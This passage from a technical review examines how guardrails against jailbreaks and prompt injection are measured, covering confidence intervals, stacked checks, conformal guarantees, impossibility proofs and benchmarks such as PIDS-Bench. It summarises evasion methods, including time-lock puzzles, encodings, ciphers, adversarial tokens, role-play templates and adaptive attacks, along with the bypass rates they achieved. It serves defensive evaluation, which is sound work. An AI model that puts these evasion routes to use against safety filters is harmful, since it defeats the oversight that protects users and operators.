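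The 5.8% is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows for error in both directions, reaches 7.1% on the same data, so a report needs to specify which it uses. When there are a few misses, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method gives the corresponding limit. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses this method to report an upper limit of 2.1% for one failure in 261 cases, more than five times the observed rate.

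Many papers instead compute the interval with the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the test items at random, with replacement, and recalculates the rate each time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* does this 1,000 times. The method is reasonable for middling rates but fails on a perfect score. If the guardrail caught every attack in the test, it also caught every attack in every redrawn version, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

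*Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents a small, fast guardrail, reports 100% detection in two attack categories. The categories contained 60 and 100 attacks, so miss rates of up to 4.9% and 3.0% remain possible. At a more sensitive threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts, a good result that still only rules out false-positive rates above 0.15%. In the service with a million requests, a rate of 0.15% would mean about 1,500 false alarms and at most 100 real ones.

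Choosing a threshold on the test data makes any detector look better than it is. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text. The best one, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, caught all 100 harmful test prompts at a threshold of 0.80. That result was guaranteed, because 0.80 was the lowest score among those same prompts. When the team scored a larger sample of 10,000 harmful prompts from the same dataset, the lowest score was 0.003, so a threshold of 0.80 would have missed at least one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* acknowledges that it also sets its 1% threshold on the harmless items it then evaluates, and notes that an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

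All these limits assume that the test attacks are independent draws from the attacks the operator will face. Fifty rewordings of one template are closer to one independent attack than to fifty, so the true uncertainty is much larger than the formula gives.

### Repeated attempts

A guardrail with a 5% miss rate catches any given attack with probability 0.95. If an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that the guardrail catches them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 64%.

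Real attempts aren't independent, so the calculation can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. A classifier normally gives identical text the same score, so sending one prompt 20 times has the same 5% chance of success as sending it once. Small variations on the prompt help somewhat more, but a guardrail that detects the underlying idea will probably catch most of them. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better than 64%, because each attempt is more likely to succeed than the one before. The calculation shows how quickly small miss rates add up, but it isn't a prediction of how a determined attack will turn out.

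A miss also doesn't always lead to harm, since the main model may refuse. And the operator can suspend accounts that are flagged repeatedly. If the guardrail detects 95% of attacks and the operator suspends an account at its third flag, an attacker making independent attempts has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of getting one past the guardrail before being suspended. Suspension helps less against attackers who can open new accounts or practise on their own copy of the guardrail.

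False positives accumulate in the same way. If each tool response has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm and the errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 responses per task will have at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless tasks. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* also measures the share of harmless tasks in which the detector flags anything.

### Two checks in a row

Many systems check both the prompt and the answer. Let d₁ be the share of attacks that the input check catches. The output check sees only the rest, a share of 1 − d₁. If it catches a fraction c of those, the combined detection rate is

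D = d₁ + (1 − d₁)c = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − c).

Replacing c with d₂, the output check's detection rate on all attacks, is correct only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If each check catches 90% of attacks on its own, independence gives a combined rate of 99%. But the combined rate could be as low as 90% if both miss the same 10 attacks out of 100 (c = 0), or as high as 100% if they miss entirely different attacks (c = 1). An operator can't tell from the separate rates alone which of these is closer to the truth. Checks that share training data or an underlying model are likely to share blind spots.

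*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a guardrail catches the answers to jailbreak prompts that it missed. The study ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts through a guardrail, sent those it didn't flag to a main model that no longer refused requests, and ran the same guardrail on the answers. Llama Guard 2 let through 34.4% of the prompts and, with the smallest of three main models, 58.9% of the resulting answers. Overall, 20% passed both checks (0.344 × 0.589), for a combined detection rate of 80%. For ShieldGemma, the corresponding shares were 79.5% and 83.5%, so 66% passed both checks. These figures count every answer that the guardrail didn't flag, and some of those answers may have been harmless.

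In a system that blocks flagged prompts, attacks caught by the first check never produce an answer, so d₂ can't be measured from production logs. A test in record-only mode can give both verdicts for every attack, and then one only has to count the attacks that neither check flagged.

The same formula applies to harmless traffic, where combining checks can increase the share of requests flagged by mistake. Two checks that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

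### Attacks present and attacks that succeed

A test can count every attack in the input, or only those that would achieve their aim if nothing stopped them. The second count depends on both the text and the main model, so replacing the main model changes that count but not the first, which depends only on the text.

Counting all attacks or only those that would succeed can change which guardrail scores higher. Suppose that 20 of 100 attacks would succeed against an unprotected main model. Guardrail A flags all 80 attacks that would fail and 10 that would succeed, so it detects 90% of all attacks. Guardrail B flags 50 that would fail and all 20 that would succeed, so it detects 70%. B has the lower overall detection rate, but it stops every attack that would succeed, while A misses half of them.

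*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports a real pattern of this kind. The two researchers, from the security company Operant AI, compared five methods that look for indirect prompt injection in a main model's internal activity. They ran 2,000 attacks against each of two open models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, with 1,000 harmless inputs in the same format for comparison. A language model judged each response twice, and unclear or conflicting judgements got a further review. An attack counted as successful only if the response visibly did what the injected text asked, not if it quoted or refused the instruction. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

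PIShield is a probe trained to separate inputs with injections from clean ones. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. The two have almost identical overall AUCs on Qwen, but very different strengths:

| Method and main model | All attacks | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield, Qwen | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
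| Attention Tracker, Qwen | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| PIShield, Gemma | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On Gemma, PIShield has a much higher overall AUC than Attention Tracker, but Attention Tracker is better at recognising the attacks that work. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and so to reject, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace of recognition but influences the response more. The overall AUC is again a weighted average, in which successful attacks on Qwen have a weight of 40%, their share of the test.

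That share is artificial because the researchers replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions to get more successes. These versions, all made with one recipe, account for 234 of the 569 successes against Gemma. A method that reacts to the recipe's wording would therefore look good at detecting success, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in wording, length or source could explain some of the pattern. They also tested only two fairly small models and one prompt format. Still, the gap was in the same direction on both models for all five methods.

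Gupta and Tembey recommend reporting both figures. The detection rate for successful attacks is closer to a measure of the harm prevented today. The rate for all attacks helps operators identify hostile users, and it remains relevant when a new main model is vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted.

### A guarantee on the false-positive rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that can provide a guarantee about false positives under one main assumption. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies it to classifiers that screen text. Its motivating example is a mail filter that sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 750 at 1.5%. A developer might not notice the difference between those rates in a test.

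The standard version of the technique starts with n harmless items that played no part in training. For each new item, the system counts how many of these score at least as high, calls that number k, and computes

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1).

The detector flags an item if p ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. If a new harmless item comes from the same source as the n others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is flagged is at most α. With 10,000 harmless items and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is just above the tenth-highest score, which is one place stricter than allowing ten false positives among those items.

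The guarantee holds for any classifier but does not cover its detection rate, so a useless detector can satisfy it by flagging almost nothing. It also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a false-alarm rate above the guaranteed limit. The main assumption, called exchangeability, is that the order of the calibration items and new items carries no information. A new product feature or a new group of customers can suddenly make this assumption false.

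Guarantees about attacks are more fragile, because attackers choose what they send. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) uses a related method to keep unsafe tool calls by agents within a fixed budget. One test used a detector that relies on overlap with the attacker's text. When the exact text no longer appeared, the detector's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. With the old threshold, violations rose above the budget, to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the changed data brought them down to 0.06% or less, but this requires examples of the new attacks.

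### Certificates for a region of activations

Kezins and colleagues try to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region, rather than testing it on sampled prompts. A region of texts is hard to define because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so they work with the vector h that the classifier computes in its last layer. The classifier's score is σ(w·h + b), the same formula a probe uses.

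They collected the vectors of 10,000 toxic prompts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate. The lowest score in the box is at the corner that uses lᵢ where the weight wᵢ is positive and uᵢ where it is negative. If this worst corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box. For example, if w = (2, −1), b = 0, and the two coordinates range from 1 to 2 and from 0 to 1, the worst corner is (1, 1), where w·h + b = 1 and the score is 0.73. The box passes at a threshold of 0.5 but fails at 0.8. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time.

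Every box failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds tested. Using several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts also failed. The paper describes this as a mathematical proof of safety holes. However, a failing corner may not correspond to any text, because it combines extreme values from different prompts across hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and there is no way to turn it back into words.

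The better evidence for real holes is that some of the 10,000 prompts themselves scored below the thresholds. The lowest score from each of the three classifiers was between 0.002 and 0.070. The two examples in the paper are plainly derogatory, so at least those aren't labelling errors. A single box around all the prompts includes these misses, so it was bound to fail.

The boxes also miss most new harmful prompts, so even a successful certificate would not have covered them. A box built for the Llama classifier from 9,900 prompts contained only 23 of 100 new toxic prompts, and using several boxes raised this to 28 at most.

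The team also fitted Gaussian distributions to the vectors and calculated the share of each distribution that scores above the classifier's threshold. At thresholds chosen to balance misses against false alarms, the share was 90% for the GPT-2 classifier, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the thresholds raised it to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but the paper's test results imply that GPT-2 then flagged 83 of 100 harmless prompts and BERT flagged 59. The percentages describe the fitted distributions, and for Llama the team had to ignore correlations between coordinates, so an 80% certificate doesn't mean that the classifier catches 80% of real toxic prompts.

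The proof covers only the last step of the classifier. It does not establish which texts the earlier layers place in the region, and an attacker's rewording affects the output of those layers. The proof also applies only to toxic text, and the paper states that it does not certify kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts.

### Impossibility results

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that for some language models no fast input filter can work. The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the version used here, the solver has to square a number t times in sequence, and cryptographers believe that no amount of parallel hardware can speed this up. The puzzle's maker knows a secret that provides a shortcut.

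The argument has four steps:

1. An attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like a string of random bits.
2. Language models use random bits to choose their words. The attacker uses the puzzle's bits to generate an ordinary, innocent prompt, which then follows almost the same distribution as genuine innocent prompts.
3. The main model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.
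4. A filter that is too fast to solve the puzzle can't tell its bits from random ones, and therefore can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem holds for any definition of harmful and innocent prompts, as long as the innocent ones are varied enough. But the third step requires a main model built to look for puzzles and obey what it finds. The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that any deployed model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In the 2026 version, they add that an outside party who imposes a filter can't inspect the main model, and so needs a filter that works for every possible model.

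The main model takes time proportional to t, up to some further factors, and the "fast" filters that the theorem rules out are those whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't necessarily rule out a guardrail with a hundredth of the main model's computing power, because t/100 exceeds t^ε once t is large enough. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability, which is more than the theorem proves. The argument also doesn't cover a probe that reads the main model's activations, because the probe benefits from the main model's own computation.

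A second theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the main model. It applies when recognising the harm in an answer takes more computation than the filter can perform. The paper notes that output filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. In the first theorem's construction, the main model answers the hidden request in the ordinary way, so an output filter could still read and block the answer.

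The 2026 version adds experiments in which encoding jailbreak prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard 2 from 34% to between 66% and 88%, depending on the encoding. This weakness is real, but it differs from the one in the theorem because decoding such text takes very little computation. *Reflex-Guard* decodes one common encoding before it scores a prompt, and it caught all 100 encoded requests in its test.

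The theorems rule out a universal guarantee for filters that are much weaker than an arbitrary main model. They don't estimate how many attacks a particular guardrail will miss. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) described the results more broadly to general readers, as holding for any filter-based system and any future technology.

Another impossibility result hardly applies to guardrails. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers defences that rewrite each prompt before the main model reads it. It proves that such a defence can't make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns similar prompts into similar rewrites. This is because safe prompts come arbitrarily close to the boundary of the safe region, so a defence with both properties must also leave some prompts on the boundary unchanged.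 The paper's statement of scope excludes discrete classifiers, output filters and systems that reject inputs, which rules out guardrails that block what they flag, although its introduction gives classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defences it considers.

### What a report of a detection rate has to state

Since no proof can yet replace testing, an operator has to rely on measured rates. To be usable, a report of such a rate must include at least the following figures:

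- the number of attacks in each category and the number caught, with a confidence interval for each category
- the number and source of the harmless items and the number flagged, with separate counts for ordinary items and those that resemble attacks
- the threshold, and the data used to choose it
- the unit of counting, such as a prompt, a tool response, a task or an attacker's goal, and the number of attempts allowed
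- the expected precision for a stated range of base rates
- the detection rate on all attacks and on those that succeed against a named main model
- for systems with several checks, the number of attacks that got past all of them
- how far the test attacks differ from the training data, and whether the attacker could respond to the guardrail's decisions
- the version of the guardrail and the date of the test

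The core of such a report could read as follows, with invented numbers. At a threshold fixed in advance on separate data, the guardrail caught 285 of 300 indirect injections, or 95% (95% interval, 92% to 97%). It flagged 12 of 20,000 harmless tool responses, or 0.06% (interval, 0.03% to 0.10%). About 61% of its alarms would be real if one tool response in 1,000 contained an injection, and about 14% if one in 10,000 did.

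## Tests on fixed sets of attacks and harmless prompts

In a fixed test, every guardrail model receives the same stored prompts, and the tester compares its verdicts with labels assigned in advance. These tests take few resources to run, and anyone with the same files can repeat them. The results depend heavily on where the prompts came from, who labelled them and how the tester combined the scores.

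### How a fixed test is built and scored

The main collection in *PIDS-Bench* contains 18,363 attacks and 16,637 harmless prompts. About half of the attacks come from three public datasets, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the rest by paraphrasing known examples. Most of the harmless prompts came from four public sets of instructions and conversations, and GPT-4o-mini paraphrased those too. The researchers kept each prompt and its paraphrases in the same portion of the data (training, validation or test) so that a detector could not do well on the test by recognising a reworded training example.

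The researchers accepted the labels that came with the public datasets. For a separate set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, they had two people check a sample of 200. The two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases, but on whether it concerned security in only about three quarters. Wrong labels therefore probably account for little of the false-positive rates on this set, though "security-related" describes its prompts only loosely.

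Testers often condense the results into F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The guardrail in the earlier example, which flagged 90 of 100 attacks and 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts, has an F1 of 0.86. A guardrail that flagged every prompt would score 0.17 on the same test. If half of the prompts were attacks, flagging every prompt would score 0.67, so an F1 means little unless the reader knows what share of the test prompts are attacks.

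The main advantage of a fixed test is that two guardrails face identical items. In an invented example, an old version catches 930 of 1,000 attacks and a new one catches 950. If each had faced its own random sample, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. When both face the same attacks, the tester can focus on the ones where their results differ. If the new version caught 25 that the old one missed, and missed 5 that the old one caught, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 tests if the two were equally good.

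### Comparisons of many guardrails

Zizzo et al. published a benchmark of guardrails in 2024. *SoK* (Wang, Ji et al., 2025), a survey with experiments, proposed judging guardrails on security, efficiency and utility together. It measured security by the share of attacks that the guardrail let through and the share that succeeded, efficiency by added delay and memory use, and utility by the false-positive rate.

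They tested 13 guardrail set-ups with nine kinds of attack, including 1,000 jailbreaks collected online, 315 harmful requests in Bengali and 600 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Another model, GPT-4o, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. These are some of the averages with Llama 3 8B as the main model, for guardrails that read only the prompt:

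| Guardrail | Attacks let through | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| PromptGuard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |

The success rates are much lower than the pass rates because the main model resists many attacks by itself. PromptGuard let through every Bengali request, yet only 4.4% succeeded, the same rate as without any guardrail. Anyone who saw only the 4.4% might wrongly conclude that PromptGuard had provided some protection.

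Pass rates for guardrails that check the answer aren't comparable with those in the table. In Wang and colleagues' results, each answer check's pass rate equals its attack success rate, so an attack that the main model refuses apparently doesn't count as a miss for an answer check, though it does for a prompt check that let it through. When GuardReasoner checks answers instead of prompts, its pass rate falls from 28.0% to 14.1%, but the share of attacks that succeed rises slightly, from 13.5% to 14.1%.

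The test also isn't completely fixed, because three of the nine attack methods revise their prompts in response to the system. One of these three succeeded at least 64% of the time against every set-up, which alone adds at least about seven percentage points to each average.

The researchers tested utility with 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic. One set-up flagged 22.1% of the toxic-sounding prompts. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of them when given only the prompt and less than 5% when also given the answer, presumably because a harmless answer clarifies the purpose of an odd prompt.

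Wang and colleagues ranked the guardrails by rescaling the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaging them. PromptGuard came first because it is fast, small and rarely flags harmless text, although it let through well over half of the attacks. GuardReasoner's prompt check came last, despite having the lowest attack success rate. It writes out its reasoning before each verdict, so it is slow and needs a lot of memory. The average gives the five measures equal weight, but a bank and a game studio would probably weight them differently.

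Wang and colleagues also tested the guardrails that are language models on 203 prompt injections from a public dataset. None of the injections made a guardrail abandon its task and produce arbitrary output, but the guardrails' ability to detect them was "modest at best". One likely reason is that several of these guardrails moderate content, and an injection doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. With only 203 injections, a detection rate near 50% would be uncertain by about seven percentage points in either direction.

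Artificial Analysis compared guardrail models on three public datasets in partnership with NVIDIA. The models tested included some of NVIDIA's own, but Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently. Each model classified 7,232 prompts: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest. The main score is the average of the three F1 scores, so XSTest counts as much as ToxicChat, which has about eleven times as many prompts.

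Averaging F1 over these datasets combines scores that aren't directly comparable, because F1 depends on the share of harmful prompts, which varies widely between them. A guardrail that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, but 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are toxic. Artificial Analysis therefore also reports recall and specificity separately, which are more useful to an operator who knows which kind of mistake does more harm.

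The results also depend on the policies that Artificial Analysis wrote. For each type of model that takes a written policy, the firm wrote one broad policy and used it for all three datasets. ShieldGemma's policy covered more than the four categories that Google advertises. The models might rank differently under a company's own, narrower policy. The test covers only single prompts, not answers, conversations or tool calls. The firm says future tests should include these, among other things.

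Testers can also alter known prompts to see whether a guardrail depends on their exact wording. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 guardrails this way, with changes such as typos, disguised keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions. Simple changes like these could evade most of the guardrails. Adding a single adversarial token, a fragment of text meant to cause a wrong classification, got past the guardrails 44.5% of the time on average.

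The best detector in *PIDS-Bench* caught 98.7% of 405 attacks with disguised characters, but its training data included the same kinds of disguise. The result shows that training can remove a known weakness, and it doesn't contradict what Bassani and Sanchez found.

### Reading the results by category

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. If the prompt passes, the guardrail compares the main model's answer with about 900 stored answers from successful attacks. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, does the lookup and judging, and checking a prompt takes 6.8 seconds on average. Most guardrails in the survey by Wang and colleagues added no more than half a second.

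The paper's headline figure is an overall detection rate of 93.9% with ChatGLM3-6B, a weakly protected main model. Its results by category are far less even:

| Attack category | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed role-play templates (two sets) | 100%, 100% | 49.0%, 64.8% |
| Encoded requests | 98.1% | 100% |
| Encoding combined with other techniques | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Automatically varied templates (two sets) | 100%, 100% | 71.9%, 86.3% |
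| Computer-optimised additions to a request | 93.8% | 61.9% |
| Prompts refined by an attacking model (two sets) | 78.1%, 75.6% | 50.6%, 66.9% |
| WildJailbreak | 87.5% | 54.0% |

Each category except WildJailbreak applies one attack method to the same 160 harmful requests. When the method uses a fixed template, the 160 prompts are largely the same text with a different request inserted, so a guardrail that has stored one of them can match the rest. This makes a perfect score on these attacks easier to get. Chang and colleagues confirmed the effect by starting with an empty store and adding attacks that the output check had caught. Detection of template-based attacks reached nearly 100% after a few examples, but stayed much lower for prompts refined by an attacking model, which vary more in meaning.

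The system also already contained material on some of the attack methods before the main test. Its stored prompts include examples from two of the methods in the table, and its paper summaries describe several others. Even so, one of the two methods with stored examples has the lowest detection rate in the table, 75.6%.

The 93.9% also equals the average of the nine sets of 160 prompts, so it can't include WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 2,000 prompts that the paper describes as coming from real interactions. If every prompt counted equally, including those in WildJailbreak, the figure would be about 90%.

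Chang and colleagues also found that GuardrailAgent caught 88.5% of the attacks that had drawn a harmful answer from the main model. The output check contributed little, catching only 15.9% of the attacks that the input check had missed.

The false-positive rate of 1.6% comes from 1,000 harmless prompts written by a chatbot, 100 of them role-play requests. The chatbot was told only to write legal, harmless prompts, and it produced requests such as one for an email to a professor. None of the published examples discusses security or quotes an attack. The paper calls the set "revised" but doesn't explain what changed. The 1.6% is too low if the researchers removed awkward prompts after seeing which ones the system flagged, but it isn't affected if they only removed duplicates.

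Even if the 1.6% false-positive rate is accurate, it may hide a higher rate for role-play prompts. The two false positives printed in the paper are both role-play, one about coaching interns and one about planning a day in Rome. If all 16 false positives were of this kind, the rate would be 16% for role-play and zero for everything else. The stored "jailbreaks" that triggered these two flags also look harmless, since one sets up a coding tutor and the other asks for a travel itinerary. The public collection they come from apparently labels some ordinary role-play as jailbreaking, and a guardrail that works by lookup repeats those errors.

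Chang and colleagues point out that the flagged prompts don't lead modern models to do anything unsafe. This confirms that the flags were mistakes, but they are still a nuisance to users like the person planning a day in Rome.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

*PIDS-Bench* was designed to measure false positives on difficult prompts as carefully as missed attacks. It contains 40,479 different prompts, counting the training data, and has five extra "stress sets" alongside its ordinary test:

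- 1,472 harmless prompts on subjects like security and system prompts, of which 872 come from public conversation and instruction datasets and 600 were written for the benchmark
- 405 attacks with disguised characters
- 2,297 prompts chosen to cover six attack categories more evenly
- 2,000 prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks
- 1,998 prompts in unusual formats, such as the structured data that a software tool returns

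The researchers trained three detectors on the benchmark's training data. Two are small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, each trained five times from different random starting points. The third only assigns weights to the words and word pairs in a prompt.

| Measure | DeBERTa | DistilBERT | Word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
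| External security-related prompts flagged | 31.4% | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| Purpose-written security-related prompts flagged | 48.1% | 48.4% | 33.2% |

A company that relied on the first two rows would expect DeBERTa to make almost no errors. But if its customers often ask about security, the detector could block close to a third of those questions.

Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, and in no training run did any of the three detectors reach an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test while keeping the false-positive rate on the external prompts to 10% or less. With F1 held at 0.95 or more, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

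The distribution of scores explains why. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the difficult harmless prompts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more, with few in between. Most of the wrongly flagged prompts therefore have high scores, and a threshold high enough to let them through would also let through many real attacks.

This result covers only the three detectors that the researchers trained. At its default threshold, a ready-made detector from the security company ProtectAI flagged only 8.3% of the external prompts but 41.0% of the purpose-written ones. It also missed 14% of the ordinary attacks, so its F1 was 0.904. Lowering the threshold raised F1 to 0.929, still below 0.95, and made the detector flag more harmless prompts.

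The word model's readable weights help explain its mistakes. Words such as "disregard", "system" and "guidelines" push it strongly towards classifying a prompt as an attack, but they are also common in honest questions about security. The model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists manipulation. A simple list of suspicious patterns did even worse, catching 3.5% of the ordinary attacks and flagging 22.9% of the difficult harmless prompts. DeBERTa and DistilBERT may rely on similar cues, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

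### Why extra training examples helped on only one set

The researchers then tried the standard fix of training on harmless prompts that look like attacks. They wrote 419 such prompts, none of which appears in the tests, and retrained both language models on them.

| False-positive rate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, purpose-written prompts | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa, external prompts | 31.4% | 31.0% |
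| DistilBERT, purpose-written prompts | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| DistilBERT, external prompts | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The change for DeBERTa on external prompts is negligible, and the one for DistilBERT could be due to chance, given only five training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no consistent difference on the external set.

The most likely reason is that the extra training prompts resemble the purpose-written test prompts. The detectors learned to recognise that kind of text as harmless, but this didn't carry over to the way people write in public datasets. Phrasing explains part of the difference. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of external prompts that contained explicit instructions, such as asking the model to play a role, and 24.7% of the others. It also flagged 37.0% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, but 4.7% of those from Dolly,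 a set of written instructions.

The training data may also have contributed because GPT-4o-mini had reworded nearly all of its ordinary harmless prompts, while the LMSYS prompts in the test kept their original wording. A detector could have learned to associate tidy, machine-written prose with harmlessness. That can't be the whole explanation, since DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of harmless medical questions from an outside source. The researchers didn't try adding hard examples from real conversations, which is the natural next experiment.

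DistilBERT also depended on familiar material when detecting attacks. It caught at least 99% of attacks written in the vocabulary of medicine, law or finance, but only 43.5% of those in programming language and code. The word model caught 91.6% of the same code attacks, so they were not especially hard to detect. DistilBERT flagged only 2.9% of harmless code, so it seems to have treated most things that looked like code as safe. On legal texts it made the opposite mistake and flagged about 25% of the harmless ones, although this varied a lot between training runs. Its F1 over all four fields was still 0.889, so neither problem is visible in the overall score.

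Format alone can also cause false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 81.1% of the difficult harmless prompts that had been put into unusual formats, about twice its 38% rate on the same kind of prompt in plain form. This matters for agents because the tool responses that guardrails check often arrive as structured data.

### Ranking and regression checks

One can reasonably argue that fixed tests are meant for ranking guardrails and catching updates that make a guardrail worse, and that it is unfair to fault them for failing to predict security. *PIDS-Bench* takes this position on its own false-positive rates, presenting them as a measure of sensitivity and not as a forecast for real traffic.

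Fixed test sets are useful for catching regressions. When the researchers added their 419 hard examples, F1 on the ordinary test barely moved, but DeBERTa's F1 on the four specialist fields fell from 0.960 to 0.947. A developer who reran only the ordinary test would have missed this drop, and one whose only difficult prompts were purpose-written would have concluded that the false-positive problem was solved. A regression check therefore needs difficult prompts from several sources, preferably including the operator's own users.

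These tests are less useful for ranking guardrails, because the order often changes with the prompts used. In *PIDS-Bench*, PromptGuard 2 flagged 10.2% of the external harmless prompts and a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 23.7%, but on the purpose-written harmless prompts the rates were 22.3% and 9.7%. In tests by Chang and colleagues, PromptGuard caught every attack based on the two fixed role-play templates and none of the encoded requests, while Llama Guard 4 caught about half of the role-play attacks and all of the encoded requests. An overall ranking of these two mostly reflects the mix of attacks in the test. A ranking is more dependable within one category and on harmless traffic like the operator's own.

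Poor results on a fixed test also deserve more weight than good ones. Anyone can copy a public attack that a guardrail misses, and the attack will succeed if the main model complies. Catching an attack shows only that the guardrail stops that prompt and close variants of it. GuardrailAgent missed nearly a quarter of the model-refined prompts, which is a practical concern for anyone who deploys it. Its perfect score on two old role-play templates is only weak evidence that it would catch a new one.

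## Tests on attacks kept out of training

A detector can score well on a fixed test because it has learned to recognise attacks, or merely because the test resembles its training data. To find out which, testers keep some attacks out of training and measure how many the detector catches. The result depends on how much these attacks differ from the ones in training, and that difference can vary widely between tests described as using "unseen" attacks.

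### How an attack can be new

An attack can be new to a detector in at least six ways:

| What is new | What the tester keeps out of training | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The test prompts and their paraphrases | The source, format and attack methods |
| Dataset | Everything from one collection | Methods that also appear in other collections |
| Method | Every attack made with one technique | The underlying requests and the format |
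| Author | Everything by one person, team or attacking model | The instructions the author worked from |
| Domain | One setting, such as email or coding | The methods and the author |
| Date | Everything after a cut-off date | Old attacks that people still reuse |

A new dataset usually has new wording and new authors, but it may contain only well-known attack methods. A new method may also just disguise requests that the detector has already seen hundreds of times. *PIDS-Bench* kept paraphrases of its test prompts out of training, which makes only the wording new. *DARWIN*'s held-out strategies were new methods, and OpenAI's withheld coding tasks were a new domain.

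The harmless prompts in the test should also come from sources not used in training. Otherwise, a detector can learn what the harmless training sources look like and flag everything else. It would then catch almost any new attack and raise no false alarms in the test, but it would flag harmless prompts from any other source.

### How an ordinary split leaks

The Mosscap dataset, used in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), shows how this happens. It consists entirely of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a secret password, and in Fomin's version each attempt comes with the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect the password. If a tester splits Mosscap randomly into training and test sets, a detector can get every test item right just by recognising that system prompt. Such a detector would also flag an innocent question to the same chatbot.

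Fomin, of the security company Zenity, trained a detector on part of Mosscap along with other datasets, and it classified 99.5% of Mosscap's official test portion correctly. A detector trained on the other datasets alone classified 79.4% of a different Mosscap sample correctly. Both samples are large, so chance explains very little of the difference.

Researchers who build malware detectors faced a similar problem earlier. If they mix programs from several years and split them at random, the detector trains on some programs newer than those it is tested on, which can't happen in real use. They also run time-ordered tests, in which the detector trains on programs up to a cut-off date and is tested only on later ones. These tests show how quickly detection declines as attackers change their methods. Guardrail developers could do the same with dated collections of jailbreaks. OpenAI did the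 reverse when it replayed human attacks from 2025 against a newer model.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

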